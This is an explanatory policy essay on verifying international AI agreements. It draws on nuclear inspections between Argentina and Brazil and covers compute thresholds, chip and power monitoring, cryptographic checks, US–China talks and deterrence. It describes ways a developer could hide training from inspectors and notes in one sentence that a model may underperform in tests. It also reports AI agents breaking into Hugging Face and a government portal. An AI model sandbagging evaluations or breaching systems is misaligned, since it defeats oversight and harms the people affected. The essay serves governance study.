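The AI equivalent of a significant quantity is a number of operations above which a training run counts as dangerous. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and some researchers have proposed raising this threshold to 10^26. Ansari notes that European regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures.

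Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 operations. A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to train an equally capable model in 90 days if algorithms became three or six times as efficient each year. It allows about 1 kilowatt per chip, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

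| | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| After one year at 3 times a year | 11,000 | 11 megawatts |
| After one year at 6 times a year | 5,400 | 5 megawatts |
| After two years at 3 times a year | 3,600 | 4 megawatts |
| After two years at 6 times a year | 900 | 1 megawatt |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. At the slower rate of improvement, a secret site could drop below that limit soon after the first year. A developer willing to run about 8,000 chips for a year could stay below it from the start.

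Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold gain each year. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A sixfold yearly gain would be faster than that historical range, but AI research has changed a great deal since 2023.

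The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall like this. Skilled designers can use less, but physics limits the savings, so the IAEA can keep using 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its significant quantity. If that amount fell by two-thirds every year, it would be less than 1 kilogram after three years, and accounting at a large enrichment plant could not detect such a small loss.

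Baker suggests lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve, so that it continues to cover dangerous training. More companies and smaller sites would then come under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible first, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones remain feasible for longer. They consider only technical feasibility and leave out consumer graphics chips. Harack and colleagues report that the best of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

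A secret site that trained last year's best model would matter less if everyone else had moved on to better ones. Secret training is more dangerous under an agreement to stop advancing, because even a modest programme could then take the lead.

### What is the chip doing?

Inspectors can test a uranium sample to find out whether it was enriched to 4 per cent or 90 per cent, but they cannot tell by examining an AI chip whether it was used to design medicines or cyberweapons. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* notes that "computations do not leave physical traces". Inspectors who visited once a month would therefore learn little about how the chips had been used between visits, unless equipment had kept a record.

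Electricity use is a simple place to start. Training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks, but so can climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip during AI and non-AI work, including training hidden inside a declared service for users.

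Software can also detect AI training by combining power readings with network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that such programs have done this with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. If the errors were spread evenly, inspectors would have to investigate 50 false alarms for every 1,000 jobs that were not AI training. Nobody has systematically tested the programs against developers who deliberately disguise their work.

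Another method is to balance the accounts for computing time, as ABACC does for uranium:

unexplained computing = total computing done − declared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how inspectors could check a developer's account of its computing. Sensors would estimate how much computing a data centre had done. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the declared work on secure machines to check that it produced the results the developer had reported.

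Small errors can still add up. If inspectors can account for all but 2 per cent of the chip time in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 730,000 chip-days go unexplained over a year. That is too little to hide the original training run in the example, which needs 2.9 million chip-days. But if algorithms became six times as efficient, the run would need only 480,000 chip-days and could be hidden in the unexplained time.

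Inspectors could also limit what chips can do. Chips usually exchange more data with one another during training than when answering users' questions. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore allow limits on the connections between chips. Where inspectors still could not rule out forbidden work, the operators would have to switch the chips off. A shutdown is much easier to verify, but it also stops harmless work, and a country that relied on AI would have to be very worried to accept it.

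Limits on connections work less well if developers can train a model on chips in several places. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, so they would inspect small data centres as well as large ones. Random checks could help. If a developer split a forbidden run into 1,000 small jobs and inspectors examined a random 1 per cent of all jobs, they would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every piece. But inspectors would have to recognise a piece of a forbidden run.

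### Checking a model without seeing it

Brazil could hide its centrifuges at Resende behind panels because inspectors could learn most of what they needed from the pipes outside. A similar compromise is harder in AI, because the code, data and weights that inspectors need to check are also what a developer most wants to hide. Harack and colleagues note that some earlier studies, including *Dual Use Deception*, judged AI inspection politically unworkable but did not consider ways to check data without revealing it.

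Their proposal depends on a "cryptographic commitment", a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file would change the code, but nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. The check would go roughly as follows:

1. While a model is training, equipment in the developer's data centre produces codes for the data, software and weights, and the inspectors keep the codes.
2. The developer later sends the actual files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have inspected and guard together.
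3. Computers there confirm that the files match the codes.
4. The computers run the agreed tests and release only the results.

Like ABACC, the neutral data centre would serve as an intermediary between the two countries, but machines would handle the secrets instead of engineers from the other side. Either government might insist on the right to wipe the machines if it feared a theft. Harack and colleagues say that construction could begin immediately, but they admit that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution.

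The equipment that produces the codes must also be trustworthy. Some advanced chips already have suitable security features, but inspectors can't check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it, so one country might fear that the other had hidden something inside. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices attached to the network. These could use older, simpler chips that the two countries made together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI machines without needing a processor that both sides trust.

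### Copies and later improvements

The uranium balance can reveal a theft because removing uranium leaves less at the plant. A model's weights can be copied without changing the original, so an inventory of models would still balance after a theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, suggests that countries jointly monitor network traffic at data centres to make it harder to move weights out. This monitoring would not stop an employee from carrying a copy out on a storage device.

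Copying also makes disarmament harder to prove. South Africa could show inspectors the metal from its bombs, but a developer who deletes a model has nothing left to show and can't prove that no copy exists. Controlling chips would still offer some protection, because anyone with a stolen model needs chips to run it on a large scale.

A model can also become more capable after its main training. Developers can train it further on a particular subject, train it on a larger model's answers, or give it more computing time for each problem. A model that stayed below the threshold during training could therefore become dangerous later, much as uranium enriched to 20 per cent is much closer to weapons grade than it looks.

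Inspectors would have to monitor how developers modify and use models, and retest the models after changes. A model may perform below its real ability in these tests, a weakness that uranium sampling doesn't have.

### How ready are the methods?

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The first four rows of the table use his ratings, and the rest follow Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues.

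| Method | What it could check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Available now | They miss chips that developers own themselves |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much a site computes | Available now for rough checks | It can't identify AI training by itself |
| Software that classifies work | Whether chips are training a model | Available now where operators cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against cheats |
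| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip performs | Needs research | Older chips would lack them |
| Devices that read network traffic | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Neutral data centre | Whether secret models and code follow the rules | Not built | Some security problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know | Could start with little preparation | Staff may be loyal or lie |

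Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. Harack and colleagues think separate devices might take only months of concentrated work to develop. They judge that rules on computing in data centres could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, but they expect that determined governments could evade the technical methods until researchers solve many remaining problems.

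If efficiency tripled every year, as in the example, a run that needed 32,000 chips at the start would need about 130 after five years. Harack and colleagues designed their system with rapid progress in mind, and it could still check small declared data centres. It would be much less help in finding 130 undeclared chips.

### What earlier inspections suggest

Baker's 2023 study is more encouraging about the politics of building such a system. He found that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear non-proliferation, American–Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans had no known major failures. Each developed from a weaker one. He recommends starting with limited AI inspections and giving inspectors powers they can expand later. Argentina and Brazil began similarly, by inspecting each other's central records before their new agency inspected plants.

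The record since then shows that such systems may not last. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) covers five international security arrangements, though not ABACC. Russia had stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty by 2023, even though the inspection methods had worked. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposal for inspections, partly to protect companies' secrets, and AI companies would object for the same reason.

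*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two parties, the countries inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, so a two-country inspectorate like ABACC is unusual. Institutions used remote monitoring far more, which would suit AI because chips work continuously and leave no trace.

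Inspectors would also be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI inspection rules to need constant revision because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months. ABACC avoids some of the cost by borrowing nuclear industry employees for particular missions. An AI agency could do the same with engineers, but they would be inspecting their employers' competitors.

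## Are the political conditions for mutual AI inspections present?

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, meet few of the conditions that let Argentina and Brazil open their nuclear plants to each other. By December 2026 they had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about accidents, but neither had publicly offered to let the other inspect anything.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

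American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the current talks began in September 2026. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the September talks took place during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led them, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

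Later that month Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the White House said the next exchange would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.)

It is unclear whether that exchange happened. United Daily News reported that the two sides had agreed to hold it on 27 November, and on 24 November the Chinese news site Caixin still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had taken place.

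Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

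The incident channel is the most practical of these agreements. In July nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) based partly on conversations with people involved in the talks, adds that the two governments should set reporting deadlines and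 decide what happens if one side fails to report.

This kind of channel depends on each country reporting its own accidents and gives the other no right to check. It is closer to the advance notice Argentina and Brazil gave each other of their enrichment announcements than to the inspections that followed.

### Neither government wants to slow down

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

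Xi has called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, but this does not commit China to slowing development. Some of China's leading experts oppose a slowdown outright. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred to treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. The Chinese experts nevertheless favoured working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

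Inspectors would have little to verify, because the United States and China have not agreed on any limit to AI development that an inspector could check. Argentina and Brazil had renounced nuclear explosives, which gave their inspectors a commitment to verify.

### The conditions compared

| Condition | Argentina and Brazil by 1990 | United States and China in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
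| Settled disputes | They had resolved the dam dispute in 1979 | They disagree over chips, trade and Taiwan | Absent |
| Contact between technicians | Diplomats and nuclear officials met every 120 days | Researchers meet unofficially; trade negotiators lead the official talks | Partial |
| Control over the armed forces | Elected presidents had taken charge of nuclear policy | Presidents make promises about military AI but have opened no sites | Partial |
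| Equality of position | Both could enrich uranium | The United States leads, above all in chips | Absent |
| Shared interest in reassuring outsiders | Both wanted trade and less pressure to join the NPT | China wants more countries involved; Trump opposes global rules | Absent |
| Little to gain from winning | They had no quarrel worth a nuclear threat | Both see AI as a source of national power | Absent |

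The dispute over chips is the most damaging to inspection, because most proposals begin by counting chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips that they rent in data centres abroad. World Journal reported that on 1 December China's commerce ministry listed this rule among its complaints, along with American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets. The two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

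If China declared its chips honestly, Washington would learn how well its export controls were working and which smuggled chips it had missed. Openness would therefore hurt China even if it had nothing forbidden to hide. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, were not trying to cut off each other's uranium supply.

Contact between technicians could improve fastest. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would need engineers as well as trade officials. Academics and former officials from both countries already meet unofficially, but they cannot commit their governments.

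Civilian control of the armed forces is harder to judge. Brazil's President Sarney could not or would not open military laboratories in the 1980s. There is no public sign that generals are holding back Trump or Xi in this way, though neither president has tested this by inviting inspectors in. In the United States, private companies also do much of the most advanced AI work. The head of Anthropic, one of these companies, is asking Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models, which suggests that the government has no clear power to do so now.

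Argentina and Brazil accepted limits after both had learned to enrich uranium, when neither had to fear being left permanently behind. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze would therefore suit the United States better than China, while an agreement that let China catch up would struggle to win support in Washington.

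The American lead in AI does not rule out talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in that lead makes him more willing to discuss AI with China. But Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Outside evaluators at the AI companies

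Rival American companies are in a different position from rival states, because Congress could order all of them to accept inspection. Some of the companies' leaders now ask for this.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic promised at the same time to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Employees of leading AI companies have also published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but their signatures do not bind their employers.

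On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

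Amodei went further in a second essay on 30 November. He wants a law requiring companies to admit evaluators with much the same access as employees, and compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. However, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller research projects continue, which will make up some of the lost time.

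Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay hours later, proposing limits on how far AI may surpass people. They suggest tracking progress with "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate it differently. Inspectors could not use it to compare companies until everyone agreed on a method.

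### Could a competitor do the inspecting?

An outside auditor and a competitor have different incentives when they inspect an AI company. An auditor has no rival product to improve with what it learns, but if the company chooses and pays the auditor, it may avoid findings that would lose it the contract. A competitor's engineers know where to look and want to find violations, but they might also exaggerate what they found or take useful ideas back to their own company.

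The two kinds of inspection also reassure different people. An audit may satisfy a government or the public while leaving a competitor unsure whether to trust the auditor. Several companies could address this by admitting the same evaluators, who would run the same tests at each company and report only whether it had kept its commitments. ABACC plays a similar role between Argentina and Brazil, but a treaty guarantees its access, whereas a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation.

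Competition law makes it riskier for AI companies to agree to slow down than to agree to inspections. A joint slowdown could count as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be lawful, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Such agreements are hard to defend on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

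Each company can still decide alone to delay a model, as Anthropic did. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all. Hiring the same evaluators is probably acceptable if the evaluators do not pass on release dates, prices or research plans. If competitors' engineers saw those plans directly, regulators might suspect the companies of coordinating their business.

Trade secret law is less restrictive, because a company can show a secret to an inspector and keep its legal protection as long as it takes reasonable steps to stop the secret from spreading, such as requiring a confidentiality agreement. In principle, it could therefore admit a competitor's engineers. But a court can only act after someone has misused a secret, and engineers cannot forget a better training method once they have seen it.

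### Start small, or build trust first?

Advocates of starting small can point out that a modest agreement needs only modest inspection, because a country would gain little by cheating on it. The United States and China could begin by running the same safety test on their own models and comparing methods. They could then let each other's technicians watch a test, and later each open one civilian data centre to the other. Mistakes would do little harm at this stage, and both sides would learn which equipment fails. Waiting is also risky because much of the technology for checking AI would take years to develop. Governments that start only when they are frightened enough to want limits may have no way to verify them.

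The contrary argument is that early inspections can succeed without telling either side much. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that its rival is honest or means to cheat. An honest rival passes every inspection, and a cheat passes each one 80 per cent of the time. After ten passes in a row, the chance that the rival is honest is:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^10) ≈ 90%

But a patient cheat would obey every minor rule until the agreement covered something valuable. It would pass all ten inspections, just as an honest state would, so the chance that the rival was honest would still be 50 per cent. An early inspection could also do harm, because an inspecting state that already expected cheating might treat an innocent discrepancy as proof of it.

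ABACC's planning directors named confidence between politicians and armed forces as one of the conditions that made their agency possible. But Argentine and Brazilian engineers had built some of that confidence long before inspections began, through small steps such as visiting each other's plants. For the United States and China, reasonable first steps would be useful even if the two countries never came to trust each other. They could include shared testing methods and incident reports, since both countries want to avoid accidents. Inspecting secret or military data centres would be a poor first step, because it could expose secrets without settling the disputes that make each side want such data centres.

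### Deterrence instead of inspection

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a policy that requires much less trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They argue that if a state saw a rival building an AI system powerful enough to dominate it, it would sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. If both sides expect this, neither should try to take a decisive lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

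Their second proposal is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and hostile smaller states by tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights against theft. Washington and Beijing could both want this without trusting each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It also fits the current talks better than mutual inspection does, because AI-assisted bioweapons are among both governments' concerns.

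Critics mostly doubt the first proposal. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they could miss a breakthrough or attack over a false alarm. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, adds that once an AI system starts improving itself quickly, a rival may have too little time to respond. He thinks states would have to set an earlier limit and watch for anyone approaching it.

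A threat of sabotage also gives each country a reason to hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make its progress still harder to judge. And the threat may not be believable, because attacking a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

Supporters can answer that spies need not see everything, since even a moderate chance of discovery might discourage a government from risking a secret project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend more openness, including inspections by AI systems that could confirm that a project stayed within agreed limits without revealing its secrets. Even with deterrence, Washington and Beijing would therefore still need a way to tell an ordinary training run from a dangerous one.
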